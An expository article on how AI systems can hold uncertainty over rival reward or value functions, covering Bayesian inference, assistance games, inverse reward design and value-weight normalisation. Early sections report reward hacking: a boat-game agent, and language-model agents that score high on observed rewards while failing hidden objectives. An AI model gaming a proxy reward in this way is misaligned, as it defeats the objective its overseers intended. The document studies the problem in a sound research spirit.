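# How an AI system can represent uncertainty over rival reward or value functions

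## What it means for an AI to be uncertain about its values

Many AI systems choose actions to pursue an objective that people have supplied. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the system reaches or each output it produces. Training pushes the system towards a policy, a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Decision theorists call a rule for scoring outcomes a utility function, and ethicists call a rule for ranking outcomes as better or worse an axiology. An AI system is uncertain about its values when it does not know which of several such rules is the right one to act on. Each of these rules is a candidate value function, whichever field it comes from.

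AI systems are usually given a fixed, known objective to optimise, which leaves no room for uncertainty about values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model of AI. It is harmless in chess, where the rules define winning. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that it is a mistake nearly everywhere else, because people are very unlikely to write down what they want completely and correctly. An earlier talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), cites King Midas and a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

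In many cases, the reward a system was given did not match what people wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat game that accumulated reward at the expense of other measures of success. The stakes are higher on social media platforms, whose algorithms typically maximise clicks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that such an algorithm will learn to make its users' clicks more predictable, although nobody asked it to.

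A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), gives the gap an exact form. Developers want some true objective r\*, which they cannot observe, and train on a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or programs that check answers. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which r\* ranks the outputs. So a proxy can have all its numbers wrong and still be well specified in this sense, provided the ranking survives. (With gambles the spacing of the numbers matters too, for reasons that come out of the theorem on utility functions below.)

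Current language models show the same failure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of small test worlds to text, each with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden one that tracks the intended objective. Without any training on the task, frontier models scored high on the observed reward but failed on the hidden one in several worlds. In a world that tests whether an agent lets itself be interrupted, the models did well on the hidden measure, but only because they had misunderstood the environment. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not fix the failures. The newest systems seem to behave better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This finding concerns how closely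 a model keeps to its task and does not show whether the task was the right thing to want.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. His usual example is a system that recommends medical treatments. The relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows them at the start of a given case, so the system has a reason to ask that it would lack if it were sure of its objective.

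Besides the difficulty of writing preferences down, another reason for an AI to be uncertain about its values is that people may not know what is right, in which case a fixed objective would build in a guess. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, says that good values do not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It also refers to "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", a line rickmossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*. Rickmossart would like firmer guidance, and the phrase does leave open what the uncertainty consists of and how a system should act on it.

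### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, in this case the claim that a certain candidate value function is the right one. Credences across all the candidates add up to 1. Bayes' rule fixes how they move when evidence e comes in:

P(U | e) = P(e | U) × P(U) / P(e)

The system multiplies its credence in each candidate by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were right, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives a new distribution called the posterior. Suppose a medical assistant gives credence 0.5 to the patient caring most about a longer life and 0.5 to the patient caring most about comfort. The patient then refuses a harsh treatment. If patients who care most about comfort refuse it nine times in ten and those who care most about a longer life refuse it three times in ten, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, which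 rescale to 0.75 for comfort and 0.25 for longer life.

Applying Bayes' rule to values requires a model of how people with given values behave, and a poor model gives poor posteriors. In Russell's example, a machine that assumes the loser of a chess game is perfectly rational might well conclude that the loser preferred to lose.

Expected value maximisation, applied to uncertain values, means choosing the option with the highest average value across the candidate value functions, each weighted by its credence, the probability the system assigns to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the problem this way. It treats the true reward as an unknown with a probability distribution that depends on the preference data, the human or institutional context and the setting in which the system runs. Bayesian value learning is the view that a system needs only one such distribution.

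### When preferences amount to a utility function

All of this assumes that a single function can capture what somebody prefers. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms, which concern preferences among lotteries, or options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A ≼ B means that the agent considers B at least as good as A.

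Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent). This is a substantive assumption, because an agent may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, which is different from judging the two equally good.

Transitivity requires that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, the agent will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It ends up with A again but has less money, even though each trade was consistent with its preferences.

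Under the continuity axiom, if A ≼ B ≼ C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This means no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every chance of it, however small, in exchange for a gain. Many people balk at this when A is their own death and C is a gain of ten dollars, yet they will accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

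Independence is the condition that if A ≼ B, then mixing both with the same chance of a third option C preserves their order. The French economist Maurice Allais found a famous problem with it. Suppose one of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those 66 pay the same under either option. Independence therefore rules out having both preferences, yet people who have both do not seem irrational.

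Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are coherent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences are coherent if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function describes the agent's preferences, but the agent need not consult it.

More than one utility function can represent the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must get 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because the second is four times the first plus one. In general, if a utility function u represents the preferences, then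 so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The zero point and the unit are conventional, but the ratios between differences in utility are fixed.

Two travellers might have the same preferences among holidays, and among lotteries over those holidays, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Nothing in these preferences shows that a unit on one traveller's utility scale is worth a unit on the other's. The same problem arises with two candidate value functions inside one AI system. Some theorists therefore want value weights, numbers that put the candidates on a common scale, in addition to credences.

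### Clinics and parks

Suppose an AI planning assistant must allocate a fixed sum of a city's money. The assistant can fund clinics, fund parks or split the money evenly. It has two candidate value functions, U1 and U2, and assigns them credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Option | U1 (credence 0.6) | U2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 10 | 0 |
| Parks | 0 | 10 |
| Even split | 7 | 7 |

Under the theorem, the 7s compare the even split to a lottery. If U1 is right, the split is exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of clinics and a 0.3 chance of parks. If U2 is right, it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.3 chance of clinics and a 0.7 chance of parks. Running both columns from 0 to 10 is a choice of scale that the theorem does not justify.

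### Doubt about facts, doubt about values, and a settled blend

The assistant might be quite sure that U1 is right and still not know what to do, because it cannot tell whether the city will find nurses for the new clinics. This is ordinary uncertainty about facts, which standard decision theory was designed to handle. The assistant keeps one value function and averages over possible outcomes.

An AI system might instead know everything about nurses, building costs and the habits of park visitors, but not know whether U1 or U2 is the right way to score the results. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) isolate this kind of uncertainty by imagining a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. The tax would make people alive now worse off, but it would slow climate change and so, on balance, raise the welfare of people in the future. The government's members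 do not know how to weigh the two groups' interests against each other, and learning more economics would not resolve this.

The two conditions are not always distinct. If "the right value function" means the one that the city's residents actually hold, then doubt about values is doubt about a fact, namely what those residents prefer. Russell's proposal treats doubt about values this way. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* does too, describing an uncertain utility function as one that takes different values in different possible worlds. In its deliberately silly example, eating cake is worth €8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, so the agent has a reason to study political history. The carbon-tax case is harder to treat this way because it is not obvious what the government could observe to learn how much future people count.

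The remaining condition, having a single value function that is a weighted sum, is easy to mistake for doubt about values. Suppose the city council sets the score of any plan at 0.6 times its U1 score plus 0.4 times its U2 score. An assistant that follows this instruction has no doubt about its values, because the weighted sum is its only value function. Yet if no further evidence can arrive, it will choose exactly as an assistant would if it had credences of 0.6 in U1 and 0.4 in U2 and maximised expected value.

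Arbital gives the example of an agent whose true utility function is U1 if a fair quantum coin landed heads and U2 if it landed tails. The coin fell inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed. If the agent thinks it can never learn the result, it will behave from then on as though it were certain of 0.5·U1 + 0.5·U2. Arbital therefore requires that some conceivable observation could resolve the uncertainty, because otherwise it does not function as uncertainty. Russell agrees that one can average over unresolvable doubt to get an equivalent problem with a definite objective, but he adds that this step is invalid once the machine can acquire more evidence about the true objective.

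A short proof in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows what separates the two assistants once evidence is available. Let V(π, R) be the value of policy π if R is the true reward function. An agent that must act on the average reward function can get at most

max over π of the average over R of V(π, R),

whereas an agent that first learns the true R can expect

the average over R of the max over π of V(π, R).

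The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the best policy for any R does at least as well under that R as a compromise policy does. The two are equal only when a single policy is best under every reward function with nonzero probability. So an assistant that is uncertain between U1 and U2 never loses by finding out which is right, if finding out doesn't itself reduce reward, and it usually gains. The assistant with the council's formula gains nothing because it has no such uncertainty to resolve.

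A philosopher could accept all this and still resist Arbital's requirement. The government with the carbon tax may never observe anything that settles its question, but it would be odd to conclude that its members are therefore certain of a compromise. The coin example shows that they would make the same choices whether they were uncertain or certain of a compromise.

### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement is over what a number like 0.6 means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theorists often read probabilities as degrees of belief, but that the formalism works equally well with objective chances. In work on AI, *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) mostly uses credences as a proxy for the shares of a population that favour each ethical theory, though it allows that they may also express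 one individual's confidence. On the population reading, if 60 per cent of residents hold U1 and 40 per cent hold U2, each resident may be certain, and a better survey would not push the figure towards 1. Another question is whether an agent's choices could ever reveal its credences separately from its value weights.

How the credences should change is also unsettled. Bayes' rule covers evidence about which candidate is right, but Szabo and Modgil want credences to respond to circumstances as well. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either one unconscious patient or a stock of insulin on which many diabetics may depend. Counting lives favours the insulin, but only if the blockade lasts, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that reliably. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence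 in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the insulin room but not the patient's room, so that each action has its own set of credences.

Letting credences vary with the action can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says roughly that an option every theory ranks higher should come out ahead. For example, one theory might score two actions 10 and 9 while another scores them 2 and 1, so that both rank the first action higher. If the credences in the two theories are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first action but 0.9 and 0.1 for the second, the weighted totals are 2.8 and 8.2, and the second action wins. Szabo and Modgil regard this not as a defect but as a relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. But for someone who thinks of credences as degrees of belief in a theory, it is hard to see why they should vary with the action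 being evaluated.

There may also be no value function to be uncertain about. A moral theory on which some goods are incomparable violates completeness, and MacAskill and colleagues note that no numerical function can represent such a theory's ranking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find the same problem in the data that developers use to train language models. Annotators must pick the better of two answers even when they cannot compare them, so they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues also want an instruction to shut down to outrank any amount of success at a task, which violates continuity. Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem because they do not even order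 the options. Credences over candidate value functions do not solve these problems if every candidate is a single function that satisfies the four axioms and the preferences it is supposed to describe do not.

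## The view that one probability distribution over reward functions is enough

Bayesian value learning treats the right reward function as one more thing an AI system does not know. Its proponents see a precedent in how AI came to handle uncertainty about the world. Russell recounts that researchers began to grapple with this uncertainty in the 1980s and that probability theory became their dominant tool. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he finds it puzzling that so few of them noticed that the objective is uncertain too. Medical software that can weigh probabilities over diseases can also weigh probabilities over what the patient wants in the same calculation, without a second theory.

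Much of the view's appeal is that many results follow from two rules, Bayes' rule for learning and expected value for choice. Together they determine when a question is worth asking, so nobody has to program curiosity separately. Russell lists further results. Given certain assumptions about its prior, a system of this kind has non-negative value to people. It generally leaves alone features of the world whose value it doesn't know, and it never has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. Even a system that knows nothing about human preferences will act to give people more choices.

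### From behaviour to a posterior

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. Early versions returned a single function, although more than one usually fits the behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states, in which an expert keeps heading for one of them. From there the expert stays put with probability 0.4 and moves to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The expert may value that state itself, or may go there only because it leads to one of the others. Since the data fit each of these explanations, the learner should keep a probability distribution over them.

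The learner begins with a prior P(R), its credence in each reward function R before it has seen any behaviour. A flat prior suits a learner that knows nothing about the rewards. If most states probably carry little or no reward, a prior that peaks at zero fits better. For simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that ties together the rewards of similar states, because whether a door is locked makes no difference to the value of picking up the treasure.

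Next comes a likelihood, a model of how a person with reward function R would act. Write Q(s, a; R) for the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b; R))

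The sum runs over every action b open to the person. The number β measures confidence in the person's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large, the person picks the best action almost every time.

Bayes' rule combines the two. If D is a record of actions a_1 to a_k taken in states s_1 to s_k, the posterior is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Π_i multiplies the likelihoods of all the observed actions. Multiplying them is legitimate only if the person follows one fixed policy throughout and is trying to earn reward, not experimenting.

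Finally, the system plans by choosing the policy π with the highest expected value, Σ_R P(R | D) · V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the value of π if R is the true reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir tested this on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated experts that performed well but imperfectly. Their learner estimated the true rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Russell, and its policies lost less reward. They also proved that when the expert is optimal and the learner observes the whole policy, the older algorithm is equivalent to choosing the single most probable reward function under one particular prior, which discards the rest of the distribution.

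### The planning assistant watches, then asks

The assistant choosing between clinics and parks can follow the same steps. With credences of 0.6 in U1 and 0.4 in U2, the expected value of clinics is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Parks have an expected value of 4, and the even split has the highest, 7, although neither U1 nor U2 ranks it first.

Suppose a resident, offered only clinics or parks, chooses clinics, and β is 0.2. If U1 is right, the probability of this choice is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.88. If U2 is right, it is about 0.12. Multiplying these by the prior credences gives 0.528 and 0.048, which rescale to about 0.92 for U1 and 0.08 for U2.

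| Option | Expected value before the choice | Expected value after it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 6 | 9.2 |
| Parks | 4 | 0.8 |
| Even split | 7 | 7 |

Funding clinics now ranks above splitting the money because the credence in U1 has passed the threshold of 0.7. How quickly the credence reaches that threshold depends heavily on β. At β = 0.02, the same choice would raise the credence only to about 0.65, and the assistant would still split the money.

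The assistant could also ask which function is right before it acts. Suppose that asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1 and brings a truthful, decisive answer. Either way, the assistant can then fund something worth 10, so asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 7 for acting at once. Asking would be worthwhile for any reduction up to 3. It would even be worth consulting the resident above, who names the better option only 88 per cent of the time, since 8.8 − 1 = 7.8 is still more than 7. But an assistant that has already seen the resident choose clinics would not ask, because it expects 9.2 from clinics and a perfect answer would add only 0.8, less than the 1 lost by asking.

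The assistant with the city council's formula is certain that a plan is worth 0.6·U1 + 0.4·U2, and it also scores the options at 6, 4 and 7. Asking would leave it with 7 − 1 = 6, so it funds the split without asking.

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two problems with building a helpful robot this way. The more obvious problem is that a robot that watches people make their morning coffee and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The solution is to make the human's reward the robot's objective and let the robot learn what that reward is. The less obvious problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to make it. A good teacher would explain the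 steps and show where the spare beans are, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does.

Their answer was a two-player game between a human and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and is now usually called an assistance game. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for how the state changes, a discount factor and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ. At the start, the initial state and θ are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. In every round, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The human teaches and the robot learns without any separate reward for doing so, because both gain when the robot understands θ.

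A small example in the paper shows how this changes the human's behaviour. The human and the robot make office supplies. To the human, a paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. An expert who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item is worth more, and would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

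A human with θ = 0.49 gets 1.02 from making two staples and 1 from making one of each, so the expert makes two staples. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 in the human's turn therefore gains 4.1 in the robot's. In general, two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by the robot's 50 of each is worth 51. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.55, and between these values the human does best to make one of each.

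Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a human steers a robot across a grid and the robot later navigates alone. An expert demonstration goes straight to the point of highest reward and stays there, which teaches the robot little besides where that point is. A demonstration chosen to teach also visits the other rewarding area. Across 500 random settings of θ, teaching demonstrations did better than expert ones on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. The robot learned best from a teacher when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's choices. If it assumes the choices are pure noise, it learns nothing from them, and if it assumes they are perfect, many values of θ predict the same path.

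They also proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ. Holders of the view consider this a strong result because, however long the interaction, one probability distribution retains everything from it that the robot needs to know about the human's values.

### A written reward as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the written function as an observation about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the environment its designer had in mind.

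Suppose a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. It doesn't occur to her that there might be lava. In the world she pictured, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce exactly the same behaviour, so her choice of one is no evidence against the other. Let w be the list of weights in the intended reward and v the list in the written one. The likelihood is

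P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ_v)

where φ_v lists how much of each feature (grass, dirt and so on) the robot meets on average when it follows v in the training environment. The product w·φ_v is thus the intended reward that the written function earns there. Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Inverting the formula with Bayes' rule gives

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ_v) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the functions Alice might have written. Because the training environment contained no lava, the posterior leaves the weight on lava about as uncertain as it was in the prior.

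Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often went through the lava, while one that used the posterior largely avoided it. The result held in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. Every method did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

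These robots did not maximise expected reward, however. If the prior on lava is symmetric about zero, the average weight on lava is zero, and a robot planning on the average will cross lava whenever that shortens the trip. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case in a sample of reward functions, which also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. Lavaland therefore supports the view's claim about learning but not its claim about planning. A defender of expected value could answer that the prior was wrong, because most surprises on a robot's route are bad for it, or that the robot should have asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well. They also concede that the method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward,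 which nobody can guarantee.

### Why exact inference is intractable

Each formula above requires a large computation. To find the likelihood of one action under one reward function, the learner needs Q, which requires solving a planning problem. It must do this for every candidate reward function, then sum over all of them to make the credences add up to 1. In inverse reward design, the likelihood contains another sum, Z(w), over every reward function the designer could have written, with a planning problem to solve for each. Statisticians call a likelihood with this structure doubly intractable.

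Ramachandran and Amir avoided computing the outer sum by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring function at random and moves there with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posteriors, so the normalising constant cancels. Over a long enough run, the fraction of steps spent at each function approximates its posterior probability. PolicyWalk also keeps the best policy for the current reward function and updates it when the reward function changes, which takes less computation than planning from scratch.

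Sampling from the posterior over rewards works in small environments. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) explain that earlier methods don't extend to large ones because they assume a finite number of states, treat reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, and replan at every sample. With deep networks, a single round of planning can take hours, and sampling would need thousands of rounds. Their alternative, AVRIL, trains a neural network to approximate the posterior with a mean and a spread for the reward in each state. A second network learns a policy at the same time, under the constraint that the rewards implied by the policy must be probable according to the first. AVRIL needs only recorded data, and they applied it to medical records and simulated control tasks. They admit that learning one policy for a whole distribution of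 rewards is "theoretically suspect". *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later introduced a new sampling method, a successor to PolicyWalk, and compared it with AVRIL.

In the hospital setting that AVRIL's recorded data come from, learning from a log is the only ethical choice. An assistance game is harder because the human reacts. The 2016 paper reduced the game to a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, who cannot see θ and so must tell the human what to do for each value θ might have. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible instructions at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human knows everything relevant to shrink the problem by an exponential factor without losing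 the optimal solution. Their version also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

Some of the difficulty is permanent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game in which the assistant sees only what the human does. They proved a hardness result for guarantees better than a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent.

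### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistance game set in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the AI assistant cannot see, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten kinds of block (counting air). There are more than 10^400 possible goals. The pair gains 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses 1 for each mistake.

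PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. It had to learn both to guess the house and to act on its guesses from the same noisy score. It first learned that placing blocks usually loses points, so it built almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

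AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. That search requires rules for scoring and for what happens next, which an assistant lacks because both depend on the person's hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next action, along with AlphaZero's usual outputs, a promising move and an estimate of how well things will go. The search scores each imagined move by its average reward over the predicted goals, which is expected value maximisation with a learned posterior. The posterior is manageable because the network predicts a distribution over block types at each of the 1,100 positions instead of listing 10^400 possible houses.

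The likelihood also needed work, because simulated humans that simply maximised reward predicted real players poorly and built much too fast. Those that only imitated recorded play predicted well but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning, using recordings of five people over 18 sessions. With such a partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's block actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, as in the early stages of training a chatbot, built about 3 per cent and reduced the partner's actions by about four.

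Sixteen people then built houses with and without help. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that, after a player corrected it by breaking one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove the others of the same kind.

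The experiment refutes the complaint that nobody can plan under uncertainty about a very large set of goals. It doesn't show how the method compares with fully trained chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues found no sensible way to apply the last stage of chatbot training to the game. The game also favours the view, since the player has the blueprint on screen and the assistant is uncertain about a plain fact. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an extension to language models in which chat messages are the moves, written task descriptions are the possible goals, one language model plays the user and another judges whether the task got done. Training on ratings of single replies gives an assistant little reason to ask clarifying questions, but in this extension it would have one, because it would be working over many turns towards a goal it does not know.

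### When nothing more can be learned

The system asks questions only while it expects evidence. Ramachandran and Amir proved in a few lines that, once evidence stops, it behaves as if it had one averaged reward function. For a given policy π, let w_π(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is then the sum over states of w_π(s) · R(s). The visits depend on the policy and the world but not on R, so averaging over reward functions affects only the second factor:

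Σ_R P(R) · V(π, R) = Σ_s w_π(s) · R̄(s), where R̄(s) = Σ_R P(R) · R(s)

The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the best policy for the mean reward function R̄. The same holds in an assistance game once the human has left and the robot works alone. In the office-supplies example, suppose the robot has learned from the human's move only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value in that range equally likely. The robot then behaves as if it knew that θ was 1/6.

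Some people object to the view because a system that maximises R̄ has a fixed objective, which the view set out to avoid. Averaging makes an extreme objective less likely, but if every candidate reward function leaves out something people care about, the average does too. Even Hadfield-Menell and colleagues complain that planning on the mean ignores "the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

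People who hold this view accept the collapse because they think it is the right answer to the problem as posed. An agent that can learn nothing more about its values, like the one in Arbital's sealed-coin example, still has to act, and by its own credences any policy that is not optimal for R̄ does worse on average. If the result looks reckless, as in the lava case, then in their view the credences or the candidate reward functions were wrong, and a different decision rule would only hide the mistake.

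They also deny that the collapse describes a system in use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it runs. The clinics example shows why averaging in advance goes wrong when such information is coming. The plan "ask, then fund whatever the answer favours" leads to clinics with probability 0.6 and parks with probability 0.4. Under the averaged function, clinics are worth 6 and parks 4, so the plan scores 5.2, or 4.2 after subtracting 1 for asking. Its real expected value is 9, because the assistant funds clinics exactly when clinics are worth 10, and the averaged function leaves out that link.

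Evidence can make this difference even if it doesn't arrive soon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a game in which the human communicates the objective only later, and until then the AI acts to maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives. A city assistant in that position would have a reason not to sell the land that the parks would need, even if it thought clinics were the more likely choice.

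## The view that probabilities need weights on a common scale of value

Averaging across candidate value functions makes sense only if their scores share a unit. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral theory is right, object that credences supply no such unit and neither do the functions themselves. Since each function's unit is conventional, anyone may multiply all of U2's scores by 10 without changing how it ranks options or lotteries. The planning assistant's choice then changes:

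| Option | U1 (credence 0.6) | U2 × 10 (credence 0.4) | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Parks | 0 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Even split | 7 | 70 | 7 | 32.2 |

The assistant has learned nothing new about the city, yet parks have gone from last place to first.

The assistant lacks a value weight to convert U2's scores into U1's unit. If U1's value weight is 1 and U2's is w, the original scores give expected values of 6 for clinics, 4w for parks and 4.2 + 2.8w for the even split. Clinics have the highest expected value if w is below about 0.64, parks if it is above 3.5, and the split if it is in between. How much U2 counts depends on its combined weight, which is its credence times its value weight. Zero points do not affect the choice, because adding 50 to every U2 score would add the same 20w to each option's expected value.

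The systems in the last section also have value weights, set by their choice of scale. In the office-supplies game, the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1, which fixes the unit for every possible θ. The philosophers object that somebody has to justify such a choice. They do not object to expected value maximisation itself, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend wherever theories are comparable.

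### Equal range and equal variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that an agent should treat the gap between the best and worst options as the same size under every theory. For the assistant, the gap is 10 under U1 and 100 under the rescaled U2, so U2 gets a value weight of 1/10 and the even split ranks first again. Multiplying a function's scores no longer affects the choice, because its value weight shrinks by the same factor.

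Lockhart applied his rule separately to each decision, which leads to cycles. Suppose an assistant has equal credence in three functions, which rank three options from best to worst as follows: clinics, parks, schools; parks, schools, clinics; and schools, clinics, parks. When only two options are open, the rule makes the gap between them the same size under every function, so the assistant chooses the option that two of the three functions rank higher. It therefore chooses clinics over parks, parks over schools, and schools over clinics, which exposes it to the money pump. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that cycles arise under every method that equalises some measure of spread separately for each decision. Equalising over all the options an agent might ever face avoids the cycles, but the agent will often have little idea where a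 given option falls in so large a set.

Equalising ranges over all possible options also has an odd result. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie. The same would hold if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

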